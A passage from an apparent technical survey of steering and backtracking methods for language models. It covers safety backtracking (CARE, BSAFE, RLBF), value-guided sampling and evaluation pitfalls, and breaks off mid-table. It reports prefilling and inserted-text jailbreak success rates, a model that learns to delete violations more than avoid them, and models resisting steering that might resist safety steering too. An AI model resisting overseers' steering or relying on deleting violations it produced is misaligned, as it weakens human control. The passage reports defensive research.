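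None of this measures fluency directly. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), which uses the same judges, argues that informativeness captures coherence implicitly because nonsense scores poorly. FASB's results at extreme strengths fit this argument. Informativeness fell to 18.51% at α = 100 and 6.36% at α = 500, while the truth rating stayed at about 90% or higher. But an informative answer can still be repetitive or clumsy. The drop in informativeness also shows that stepping back doesn't protect the text if the steering that follows is too strong.

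### A separate guard model

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate classifier, the guard model, as its detector. The program hides the newest 40 tokens from the user, and the guard checks the whole answer every 20 tokens. If the guard finds harmful content, the program deletes the hidden tokens and the model rewrites that part with some form of intervention, up to five times.

One intervention was contrastive decoding, a form of output-space guidance that subtracts the logits of a model without safety training. Another was to have the model replace the deleted text with a brief self-criticism, starting with an apology, to guide what follows. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on prompts that test safety. Quality is how often a judge preferred the answer to GPT-4o's, and waiting is the average number of tokens the user had to wait for.

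| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Quality (%) | Waiting (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding at every token | 6.55 | 0.01 | – |
| Step back and resample normally | 10.06 | 58.34 | 66.2 |
| Step back, contrastive decoding | 4.57 | 49.63 | 57.7 |
| Step back once, then contrastive decoding to the end | 3.54 | 45.41 | 39.9 |
| Step back, self-criticism | 4.53 | 55.95 | 57.1 |

When contrastive decoding ran at full strength all the time, it destroyed nearly every answer. Restricting it to the deleted stretches kept most of the quality and lowered the rate of harmful answers. These results are stronger evidence for selective intervention than FASB provides.

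Without any intervention, 12.28% of answers were harmful, and resampling alone reduced this only a little, even with five attempts. The prompt and the text already written probably made another harmful passage likely, so something has to change before the model generates again.

The version that steps back only once follows the same plan as FASB. At full strength, it was safer than repeated checking but gave worse answers. At three quarters of that strength, it was less safe than repeated checking (9.57% against 7.32%) and still gave worse answers. Its waiting figure seems too low, because even one step back should add another 40 tokens to the wait whenever it happens.

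### Models trained to step back

A model can also learn to act as its own detector. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a reset token after an unsafe opening. The user sees only the text after the token, but the earlier text stays in the model's context, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

The first stage of training used examples of unsafe openings followed by a reset and a safe answer. The second used pairs of better and worse responses, which rewarded resets after unsafe text and penalised resets that replaced a safe answer with an unsafe one. On 1,033 harmful prompts, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% after the same training without resets. For Gemma 2 2B, the rates were 6.1% and 10.8%. The first stage alone did little, because the models then rarely reset.

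After the second stage, Llama reset on 49.9% of the harmful prompts, far more often than the comparison model gave an unsafe answer, so many resets were false alarms. In one example, the model refused, reset and refused again. On these prompts, resetting delayed the first useful token by about a second and cut the rate of useful tokens by about 12%. Lowering the reset token's logit by 5 removed most of this slowdown with similar safety, but lowering it by 20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers. On ordinary prompts, resets were rare enough to leave speed nearly unchanged.

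A reset is wasteful if one bad sentence appears on the third page. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of the same name that corrects only the bad passage. The model writes a backtrack marker, repeats the harmful words to show the program what to remove, writes a replacement marker and continues with a safe version.

BSAFE was tested with prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, including the beginning of a toxic passage. On Gemma 2 9B, the attacks succeeded 52% of the time against the ordinary model, 45% against a model trained to reset and 9% against BSAFE. The test had only 100 examples, built in the same style as BSAFE's training data, which probably favoured BSAFE. Scores on two sets of maths problems hardly changed.

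Training on BSAFE's data caused a large loss of quality that those maths scores did not measure. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on that data with an ordinary one on chat prompts. A judge preferred the BSAFE model's answers only 28.2% of the time, probably because the training answers were generic. Sel, Keshava and colleagues instead made their training data by inserting harmful passages into good answers from the model itself, which raised the preference rate to 49.4%.

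The newer method, RLBF, also replaces BSAFE's repetition with a shorter command. The model names the type of violation and writes a token that means "backtrack by X", and the program removes the previous X tokens from the output. After training on examples, the model practises on its own answers while a second model, the critic, grades them:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without stepping back | +1 |
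| Steps back from a violation and continues well | +1 |
| Steps back from a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Steps back when nothing was wrong | −0.5 |
| Leaves a violation in place | −1 |

On a set of harmful chat requests, attacks succeeded 24–28% of the time against ordinary models and 1–2% against RLBF models. When attackers inserted harmful text partway through an answer, the rates were 68–81% and 3–7%. Training on the improved examples alone worked as well against inserted text, but let through 14–17% of the harmful requests without it. RLBF models' accuracy on general knowledge, reasoning and maths stayed within half a point of the ordinary models'.

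Most of the improvement on harmful requests depends on stepping back. When the researchers blocked the backtracking tokens, the attack success rate in one test rose from 1% to 18%, close to the ordinary model's 24%. The model had apparently learned to delete violations more than to avoid them, which the rewards allow because a clean answer and a corrected one both earn +1. A weaker critic, right 82% of the time instead of about 98%, raised the attack success rate only to 2–4%. The penalty for needless steps back should discourage false alarms, but attack success and benchmark accuracy don't measure how many remain.

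All three methods deal with unsafe content, which is easier to recognise than most faults in steered text. Zhang and colleagues warn that invented facts and reasoning errors could be harder to spot afterwards. Applying these methods to text damaged by steering would require training examples of drifting or repetitive text, and the model would have to detect the damage while steering distorts its activations.

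### Self-correction while steering stays on

Some models do notice without any such training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) prompted five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them at every token towards an unrelated concept. They set each steering vector's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for answering the question and avoiding the steered topic.

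In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probabilities while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75, marking the second down for a stray reference to Snell's law in optics.

Such recoveries are rare. Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of steered answers and improved in 3.8%, while the four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The main test used vectors from a tool that splits activations into recognisable concepts, but contrastive vectors built from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect isn't peculiar to the first kind. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed an unannounced return to the question.

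Telling the model to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself going off-topic raised restarts to 31.7% and successful corrections to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that succeeded stayed the same.

McKenzie and colleagues also took the off-topic openings and let the model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In the matching steered runs, it restarted in 2–3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. The off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a correction, and continued steering makes it harder for the model both to notice the problem and to fix it.

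After stepping back, FASB turns steering on because its detector looks for a missing behaviour. If a detector instead finds damage from steering, it is probably better to turn the strength down before regenerating, though FASB's experiments don't test that case.

McKenzie and colleagues also found that recent on-topic text only partly explains why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Continuations scored 8.7 with no on-topic text before them, 30.4 after an unsteered on-topic opening of the same length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Selection probably accounts for part of the difference between the last two scores, because the 447 cases were ones in which the correction had already improved the answer.

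Self-correction leaves the failed attempt in the answer, so it can't replace backtracking. It can also work against the user, because a model that resists a distracting steering vector may also resist one the user added to improve honesty or safety.

### What a step back costs

If an answer has T tokens and the program steps back once by s tokens, the model generates T + s tokens in total. Starting again from the beginning after detection at token j takes T + j tokens, and checking only the finished answer and then regenerating it takes 2T. For a 500-token answer with an error detected at token 400, stepping back 10 tokens takes 510 tokens, starting again takes 900, and checking only at the end takes 1,000.

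Stepping back saves much less when answers are short. At β = 0.5, FASB's detector fired at about token 17 on average, an estimate that uses the midpoint of each later range in its counts. Returning to the start therefore regenerates only about seven more tokens than stepping back ten.

Repeated checks can take more compute. As with block-level rejection, a block that fails 80% of the time takes five attempts on average, and more if the same context keeps causing the failure.

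False alarms add up over a text, as independent token errors do. With a 1% false alarm rate per check, checking a 200-token answer every 20 tokens instead of after every token would lower the chance of at least one false alarm from 87% to 10% if the checks were independent. Neighbouring checks usually agree, so the real difference is smaller. After a single false alarm, FASB steers the rest of the answer.

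The command the model uses also affects how many tokens a correction takes. RLBF used an average of 72.6 fewer tokens per corrected answer than BSAFE, which has to repeat the bad passage. This saved about 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model. Both methods leave the bad text in the model's context. That seems harmless for unsafe content, but it could be a problem for repetitive text.

A program that removes text must also restore the model's memory to its earlier state. In an ordinary transformer, the program cuts the stored keys and values back to the right position. Some newer models have layers that compress all the text so far into a running state, which can't be cut back this way. *CLOSE* (2026), a method that stops models from describing objects missing from an image, therefore saves that state for each of the last 16 steps. To go back further, it would need to save more states or process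 the text again.

### How stepping back fails

A step back works only if it reaches the error. If the text goes wrong at token 20 and the detector fires at token 35, a ten-token step back keeps tokens 20 to 25, and the model continues from the mistake. In CARE, hiding more tokens in a buffer and deleting more at once worked much better than extra attempts. Extra attempts stopped reducing harmful answers at about 4.5%, while a larger buffer reduced them to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens. Answer quality fell gradually with either change.

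Backtracking can loop if the program always picks the most probable token, because regenerating from the same place without any change gives the same text and the detector fires again. Random sampling helps only if good continuations are reasonably likely. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026), which corrects image descriptions, blocks the rejected word and its synonyms before trying again. For code, *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) lowers the weight of continuations that have already failed. After two failures in the same place, it uses the model's uncertainty to look for a better place to return to. FASB avoids loops by never checking again, so it can't catch damage that its own steering causes. A cap on attempts also ends the loop, but may leave the last bad attempt in the text. None of these rules controls how often each acceptable text appears, as random-walk backtracking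 aims to do.

A chat program usually shows tokens as soon as the model writes them, so the user would notice if it deleted any. To avoid this, it has to hold back at least as many tokens as it may need to delete. At 50 tokens per second, holding back ten tokens for FASB delays the first word by 0.2 seconds, and holding back 40 for CARE delays it by 0.8 seconds. A reset can delete the entire answer, so the program must either hide the answer until it is finished or let the user watch it disappear.

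## Random-walk backtracking with an imperfect scorer

VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), a method from Rohatgi and colleagues, backtracks at random rather than when a detector fires. At every step, it either adds a token or deletes the last one, with probabilities that depend on a twist function ψ. If it runs long enough, the finished texts follow the target distribution σ even when ψ is inaccurate on unfinished ones.

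### How scoring errors build up

Token-level rejection picks each token in proportion to p0 · ψ and never revises it. This is exact if ψ equals the optimal twist ψ*. Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples of what happens when ψ differs from ψ*.

In one example, the base model writes `a`, `b` or `c` with equal probability, and a text passes if it contains no `c`. On average, half the tokens in passing texts are therefore `a`. Suppose the scorer is perfect except that it rates every partial text ending in `a` 10% too high. Token-level rejection then picks `a` with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. The surplus of `a` tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the length.

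| Length | Average number of a's in the target | With token-level rejection | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

At 10,000 tokens the two distributions barely overlap, although no score was more than 10% off. A particle filter that drew its tokens the same way would correct this. It divides each particle's weight by the score of the text so far, which is 10% too high after an "a", so the surplus cancels at the next step. Token-level rejection keeps the surplus because it has no weights.

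In the other example, the score arrives one step late. The base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each 1 multiplies the final score by e (about 2.72), so 73% of the target's tokens are 1s. The scorer gives each partial text the correct value for that text without its last token. No score is off by more than a factor of 1.9, but the two possible next tokens always get equal scores, so token-level rejection writes 1s only half the time. Its output diverges from the target by 0.12 nats per token, or 24 nats over 200 tokens. The late score still shows whether the previous token was a good choice, but a method that never backtracks can't use that information.

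Errors don't build up in this way if the scores are consistent, meaning each equals the average of the scores one token later. A consistent ψ is the optimal twist for some other scorer, and token-level rejection samples exactly from that scorer's target. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why scorers that are consistent by construction have guided token choice better in practice. A network trained by regression on rollouts need not be consistent.

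### The VGB rule

From a partial text x, the program can make two kinds of move:

- add a token y, with weight p0(y | x) · ψ(x + y)
- delete the last token of x, with weight ψ(x)

The algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 1 and draws one move. The move must lengthen the text if it is empty and shorten it if it is finished.

Suppose the current text has a score of 0.4 and only two tokens can follow. The first has a base probability of 0.7 and leads to a score of 0.2, which gives it a weight of 0.14. The second has a base probability of 0.3 and leads to a score of 0.5, which gives it a weight of 0.15. Deleting the last token has a weight of 0.4, the current score, so the three weights add up to 0.69. The program therefore deletes the last token with probability 0.4/0.69, or 58%, adds the first token with probability 20%, and adds the second with probability 22%. The chance of going back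 is above 50% because the current score is higher than 0.29, the average score of the continuations weighted by base probability.

The same comparison corrects the late scores. After a 0, the continuations score lower than the current text, and the program deletes the 0 with probability 65%. After a 1, they score higher, and it deletes the 1 with probability only 41%.

The intermediate scores can be wrong without changing the distribution of finished texts because every move has an equally frequent reverse move. In the long run, the program moves from x to x + y at a rate proportional to p0(x) · p0(y | x) · ψ(x + y). It moves back at a rate proportional to p0(x + y) · ψ(x + y), which is the same number. The time spent at any text is proportional to the total rate of moves out of it. The only move from a finished text is deletion, so the share of time spent there is proportional to p0 · ψ.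 If ψ equals the true score φ for finished texts, this is p0 · φ, the target distribution.

VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They used it to turn rough counts of the solutions to a problem into nearly uniform random solutions. In VGB, the twist function replaces the rough counts.

### Why the walk is slow

If the scores are consistent, the weights for adding a token sum to ψ(x), which is also the weight for deleting one, so the chance of going back is exactly 50%. Each step makes the text one token longer or shorter with equal probability, and after T steps its length has typically changed by only about √T. A text of H tokens therefore takes about H² steps to finish, which is 1,024 steps for 32 tokens and 40,000 for 200. Better scores don't make this faster, because the chance of going back is 50% even when every score is perfect.

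Momentum makes the walk faster without changing its long-run distribution. The program records whether it last added or deleted tokens and tends to continue in the same direction. Earlier theory on the Sinclair–Jerrum walk shows that momentum helps most when the scores are nearly accurate.

Each step of the full rule also needs a score for every possible next token. For a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues approximate the rule by drawing 32 candidates from the base model. They weight each candidate by its score and weight deletion by 32 times the score of the current text.

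### What the guarantee requires

The main guarantee requires every score of an unfinished text to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimal twist, and the final score to be exact. The number of steps needed to bring the finished texts as close to σ as the user wants is then on the order of H² · (1 + ε)⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. Errors of up to a factor of 2 therefore multiply the bound by 16, regardless of the text's length.

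"Exact" here means only that the program can compute φ for a finished text. A cheerfulness classifier meets this condition if the user defines the target by that classifier's output. The classifier's mistakes then become part of the target, and VGB reproduces them.

The proof also assumes that the walk stays in place on half of its steps. Without these pauses, the text's length would alternate between odd and even, and its distribution would never settle. A walk stopped after a fixed number of steps usually ends on an unfinished text, because even with perfect scores it spends only 1/(2H) of its time at finished texts, or 1.6% when H is 32 tokens. Repeating the run until it ends on a finished text raises the total to the order of H³ steps, though longer pauses at finished texts can bring it back to H².

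A second guarantee doesn't require the final score to be exact and assumes only a limit on the average error over the target's texts. It requires on the order of H⁵ steps and is weaker, ensuring only that most of the target's texts keep at least a minimum share of their proper probability. With H = 32, an average error of 10% and a tolerance of 10%, that minimum is about 1/18,600, so the guarantee is useful mainly to someone who draws many texts and keeps the best.

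Even this average condition is hard to meet, because regression on rollouts makes the errors small on the base model's texts, which may look very different from the target's. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that small average errors on the base model's texts aren't enough for any algorithm unless they are exponentially small.

### Stopping at the first finished text

In all their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues return the first finished text that the walk reaches. This saves many steps but gives up the guarantee.

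The two-word hotel review from the section on twist functions shows the size of the bias. Half the target's reviews start with "Tiny", but with a useless twist that scores both first words 0.5, token-level rejection starts with "Tiny" 70% of the time. With the same twist, VGB finishes a review from "Tiny" with probability 37.5% (0.3/(0.3 + 0.5)) and from "Bright" with probability 58.3% (0.7/(0.7 + 0.5)). Otherwise it deletes the word and starts again. The first finished review starts with "Tiny" 60% of the time, so the shortcut of stopping there halves token-level rejection's error relative to the 50% target.

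More backtracking would remove more of it. If the twist scored both first words 5 instead of 0.5, the share would be 51.8%, but a review would take about 26 steps on average instead of 5.

### Bracket sequences and test cases

Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small transformer to write balanced sequences of round and square brackets, such as "[()]". When given an opening made only of round brackets, which were rare in its training data, the model completed the sequence correctly 2.8% of the time. Each method drew 3,000 completions of 17 tokens, guided by a trained twist with no exact final score. Block best-of-N writes several candidates for the next block of tokens and keeps the one with the highest twist.

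| Method | Average steps | Correct (%) | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8 | 43 |
| Token-level rejection | 17 | 58.0 | 132 |
| Block best-of-N, 8 candidates of one token | 136 | 97.5 | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2 | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4 | 120 |

VGB was nearly as accurate as block best-of-N and produced far more varied output. It took 393 steps, somewhat more than the 289 that the H² rule predicts for consistent scores. Backtracking was useful well before the end of the output. Token-level rejection most often made its first mistake at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth token, and the average score dropped soon afterwards.

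A separate test supplied exact final scores for 12 openings and measured how far each method's opening brackets were from their proper positions. The average error across openings was 0.25 for VGB and 0.39 for token-level rejection. Adding momentum removed this advantage, giving errors similar to those of token-level rejection. Whole-text rejection, which has no error, took an average of 604 steps, compared with 416 for VGB. It is still practical for texts this short with pass rates of 1–10%.

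In a more realistic task, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote tests for a short Python function. VGB matched the proper distribution of test lengths better than token-level rejection did, with an error of 70 against 92. The two methods did about equally well on the object types in the tests and the number of distinct tests.

On this task, VGB was more accurate than token-level rejection when the scorer used the average of the model's activations over all the tokens so far. It had no advantage when the scorer used only the activation at the last token, perhaps because that activation mostly reflects recent tokens. Many probes, including FASB's, use only the last token's activation, so an existing probe may not work with VGB.

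The delay from the second example can also occur in trained scorers. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task in which the last token of each group of four or five shows whether the earlier ones were right. The networks soon learned to score that last token but took much longer to learn to score the one before it. During that stage of training, VGB found correct texts faster than token-level rejection, even when measured in seconds of computing time, and its advantage grew as the texts got longer.

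### Sentences without the letter "e"

In the experiment closest to coherent steering, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a one-sentence story without the letter "e". Each story had exactly 32 tokens. Only 6 of 10,000 ordinary drafts passed, so rejecting whole drafts until one passed would take about 1,700 drafts, or 53,000 tokens, per story.

Rohatgi and colleagues trained no scorer for this task. A partial text of t tokens gets a score of α^(32 − t) if it has no "e" so far and 0 otherwise, where the constant α (unrelated to steering strength) lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If z is the total probability of the next tokens that contain no "e", the chance of going back is

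α / (α + z)

With α = 0.3, VGB backtracks 25% of the time where z is 0.9. It backtracks 97% of the time where z is 0.01 because nearly every natural continuation needs an "e". VGB therefore tends to back out of dead ends, while token-level rejection has to continue with whatever passes. In one story produced by token-level rejection, a character wants to buy two "hamburgars". VGB can also get stuck, and one 16-token story took 148,251 steps.

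Each method generated 1,000 stories at each setting. GPT-4o-mini judged which story in each pair was more coherent, and a larger Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters measured how probable the stories were. VGB did better on both measures across a broad range of α. Its advantage in probability grew as the stories went from 8 to 16 to 32 tokens. Its advantage in judged coherence also grew from 8 to 16 tokens, but was about the same at 32 as at 16.

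This is direct evidence that backtracking can keep constrained text coherent, but it comes from a very small model and texts of about two dozen words. The comparison also left out particle filtering and weighted rejection, which correct the same distortion. The constraint was a forbidden letter, which is easier to detect than a drift in tone.

None of these experiments used activation steering. If a user took the steered model as p0, VGB would sample from that model's texts in proportion to their score. To keep the base model as the reference, the user could draw the 32 candidates from the steered model and multiply each one's weight by p0/q, as a particle filter does.

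### Stepping back by a fixed number of tokens

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that is simpler and much faster. After each token, a small classifier, called the verifier, predicts whether the text can still end correctly. If it predicts that the text can't, the program deletes the last B tokens and generates B new ones, always choosing the most probable token. It can do this at most Q times per text. Choosing the most probable tokens should make the text less unusual, and unusual openings seem to cause many of the model's mistakes.

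Botta and colleagues also worked with bracket sequences. Where their model had made a mistake, ordinary sampling from the same point succeeded 33% of the time. Deleting one token first raised this to 37%, deleting four to 59% and deleting eight to 79%. The cause of a mistake therefore often lies several tokens before it. On 10,000 new prompts of an unusual kind, the full method with Q = 4 and B = 4 reduced errors from 462 to 200. With sampling limited to the more probable tokens, it reduced them from 240 to 179.

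They then had CodeLlama, a code model with 7 billion parameters, write test cases for a Python function. The table shows the share of requested tests that were both correct and distinct, with standard errors over five runs.

| Verifier | Maximum steps back (Q) | Tokens deleted (B) | Correct and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.660 ± 0.042 |
| Random | 4 | 4 | 0.663 ± 0.027 |
| Trained | 4 | 4 | 0.714 ± 0.011 |
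| Trained | 10 | 4 | 0.692 ± 0.025 |
| Trained | 4 | 10 | 0.622 ± 0.046 |
| Perfect | 4 | 4 | 0.719 ± 0.022 |

Backtracking at random places did not help, so the benefit depends on finding the right place. The trained verifier did almost as well as a perfect one. Deleting ten tokens instead of four made the results worse than no backtracking, possibly because regenerating good text gives the model new chances to make mistakes. The main gain of about five points is only slightly larger than the baseline's standard error of about four, so chance could explain part of it.

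The fixed-step method requires the user to tune B, Q and the verifier's threshold, for which 0.1 worked better than 0.5. VGB uses its scores instead of these three settings. The fixed-step method is also not designed to match σ. Botta and colleagues define success as producing one valid text, which is often all a user of steered text wants.

### The link to particle filtering

Golowich and colleagues proved that VGB visits exactly the same collection of partial texts as a certain particle filter if the two share their random draws. Each time VGB reaches a partial text by adding a token, it explores some number of continuations before deleting that token. The particle filter gives the partial text the same number of continuations but extends them in parallel.

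If b is the chance of going back, the average number of continuations is (1 − b)/b. In the example with the score of 0.4, b is 58% and the average is 0.29/0.4, or about 0.73. That is also the importance weight that a particle filter with the twist-induced proposal would give the text. An overrated text therefore leaves fewer descendants in both methods.

The number of particles varies in this filter, whereas ordinary SMC keeps it constant. With consistent scores, each partial text has one continuation on average but often has none, and a single start has a 1/(H + 1) chance of producing any finished text of H tokens. For 32 tokens that is 3%, so the user needs about 33 starts, each of which visits 33 partial texts on average. The total number of visits is therefore close to H², the number of steps in VGB's walk. Running the starts in parallel would shorten the wait, but Golowich and colleagues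 say it is unclear how generally this would be efficient.

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) proves that VGB is a special case of what it calls a Markov chain with rewinding, a random process that continues until it reaches a target state. This description fits the practical version of VGB better than the version with the guarantee, because the practical version stops at the first finished text.

Ordinary SMC can match VGB's main guarantee under nearly the same conditions. It needs on the order of H particles and an extra step that sometimes rejects the result and starts again. The total work is also on the order of H², but SMC does it in H rounds with all the particles running in parallel, while VGB has to take its steps one after another. At 50 steps per second, a 200-token text would take one SMC run 4 seconds on hardware that can hold all the particles, and VGB about 13 minutes. Under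 the weaker condition on average errors, SMC's guarantee is also stronger, since it bounds the distance to the target when the final score is exact. VGB's practical advantage is that it uses less memory, because it holds only one text at a time.

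## Comparing methods on coherence, reliability and cost

Researchers have mostly tested these methods in separate studies, with different models, behaviours and measures. VGB's coherence results come from sentences without the letter "e", FASB's from questions about common misconceptions, and SMC's quality ratings from grammar practice. Anyone choosing between them for another task will usually have to run a new test, and small decisions in its design can change which method performs best.

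### A procedure for a fair test

1. Fix the task. Write down what counts as showing the behaviour, choose one model and one set of sampling settings, and collect prompts like those the finished system will receive. Reserve some of them for tuning.
2. Fix the compute budget for each reply.
3. Tune every method on the tuning prompts, with the same number of trials for each.
4. On the remaining prompts, generate several replies per prompt at several settings of each method's main control, such as the steering strength, the number of particles or the detector's threshold.
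5. Have a judge that no method used during generation rate behaviour, fluency and relevance separately, without knowing which method wrote the reply.
6. Plot behaviour against coherence, with one curve per method, and compare the methods where their coherence is equal.

Curves of behaviour against coherence matter because a method that shows more of the behaviour at lower coherence may just be steering harder. Rohatgi and colleagues' test on bracket sequences is a good example of how to compare methods across settings. They ran block best-of-N with five block lengths and five numbers of candidates, and plotted accuracy against variety for all 25 settings. The largest number of candidates, 32, matched VGB's use of the base model.

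The baselines should include the unsteered model, a prompt that asks for the behaviour, and best-of-N sampling from both. Another baseline is to sample as many replies from the steered model as SMC is allowed to generate, such as 16, and keep the best one.

### AxBench and joint grading

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a way of grading steered text that many later studies reuse. A model answers ten everyday instructions for each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while a method steers it towards the concept. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), for relating to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The combined score is the harmonic mean

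3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that barely includes the concept gets 1.5, and a fluent answer that ignores the instruction gets 0.

Combining the ratings for each answer before averaging reveals a failure that separate averages miss. Suppose half of a method's answers show the concept but are gibberish, and the other half are fluent but lack the concept. Its concept and fluency ratings both average 1, the same as for a second method whose answers all score 1 on both. If all the answers are relevant, the combined score is 0 for the first method and 1.2 for the second.

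For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. Across two Gemma 2 models, prompting averaged 0.894, three kinds of fine-tuning 0.615 to 0.741, and difference-of-means steering 0.239. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features, scored 0.165. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same score to argue that sparse autoencoders can outperform the simple baselines, so studies that share a measure can still rank methods differently. Most AxBench concepts are about particular words or topics, so it is weaker evidence about behaviours such as honesty.

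Using a wider set of measures can also change the ranking. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models and plotted the concept score against the average of eleven side effects, including losses in knowledge, maths and safety. Some steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's combined score, but none produced more of the concept than prompting without also causing more side effects. The table shows changes from the unsteered Gemma 2 2B on English prompts, on the scale from 0 to 2.

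| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Learned vector with a gate, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Learned vector with a gate, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Each row shows one setting, so the table doesn't show whether the all-layer gate would still beat prompting if the user lowered its strength until the two were equally relevant. The results also depended on the prompts. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues switched to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most methods' concept gains changed only modestly, but 11 of 13 methods lost more relevance and 9 lost more fluency.

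The results of steering also depend on the model and on whether the aim is to add something to the text or remove it. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested three steering methods on four models, each with and without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Steering added concepts to the plain models' text but made it much less fluent, and it barely affected the instruction-tuned models. Prompting and fine-tuning were better at adding a concept, while steering was better at removing toxicity.

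### Traps in the measures

Perplexity under the base model favours methods that sample towards the base model. Rejection sampling, SMC and VGB all target a distribution that includes the base model's probability p0, so their texts tend to have low perplexity whether or not readers find them better. Measuring perplexity with a second model from the same family, such as the larger Qwen model in the test of writing without the letter "e", only partly fixes this, because the two models probably assign high probability to much of the same text. That test also used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, which are more independent evidence.

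Perplexity can be uninformative even when measured with an unrelated model. Macocco and colleagues measured it with OLMo 2 13B and found a rank correlation of 0 with judged fluency across 48 combinations of model and method. Loops such as "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" had low perplexity, while inventive, fluent sentences had high perplexity. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total, correlated with fluency at 0.81. It works because steered models tend to repeat the target word, and Macocco and colleagues doubt it would detect subtler damage.

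A scorer that guides generation should not also grade the result, because selection favours texts the scorer overrates as well as good ones. In Kanai and colleagues' experiment, best-of-N's lead over RE-Control shrank by more than half when one reward model guided generation and a different one graded the results. *Steerable by Design* (2026) also uses separate scorers when it trains an attacker to remove a steered concept. A small judge supplies the training rewards, and GPT-5.6 Luna gives every reported score. But the small judge learned from GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings, so the two may still share errors.

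SMC also ends with several texts, and the choice among them affects the result. Drawing one at random in proportion to the weights tests how well the method samples from its target. Returning the highest-scoring text adds a round of best-of-N, which would help any method. If half of a steered model's replies are good, a perfect selector finds a good one among 16 in more than 99.99% of runs. A fair test therefore compares SMC's best particle with the best of 16 steered replies, or a random particle with a single reply. Always picking the top text can also make replies more alike, which AxBench's score doesn't detect. *MAxBench* (2026) adds two measures of diversity.

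A method's average success rate may not show whether it always fails on some prompts. A 90% success rate could mean that every prompt succeeds nine times out of ten, or that a tenth of the prompts never succeed. With a reliable check and up to three attempts per prompt, the success rate rises to 99.9% in the first case but stays at 90% in the second. Five replies per prompt are enough to tell these cases apart, since a prompt with a 90% success rate would fail all five only once in 100,000 tests.

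Reporting the best score among the settings tried also overstates performance. With 100 prompts and a true success rate of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points. If 14 settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 5 points too high. AxBench avoids this by testing the chosen setting on separate instructions. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) reports each concept's maximum over the steering strengths, which could inflate the scores of methods with more settings to try.

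### How far to trust a judge of fluency

Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 texts themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, and compared their ratings with those of the judge, OLMo 2 32B. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.78 for the presence of a concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. The fluency ratings matched exactly in 85% of cases and differed by the full two points in only 15 cases. The judge was more lenient than the human raters about instructions. For example, it tended to accept a definition of the word "belief" as a response to "explain a belief", while they did not.

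Ratings on finer scales are less reliable. Zhou and colleagues checked Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of 100 texts from diffusion language models. The judge matched the human consensus on 99% of sentiment labels but only 73% of fluency ratings, which ran from 1 to 5. For texts that it gave a 3 for fluency, the match was 55%. Two of the researchers agreed about fluency only 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.24. These figures may be too high, because the two researchers marked whether they agreed with the judge's rating rather than giving their own.

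The worst result comes from mostly fluent text. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two LLM judges with experts on 320 summaries, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement.

| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
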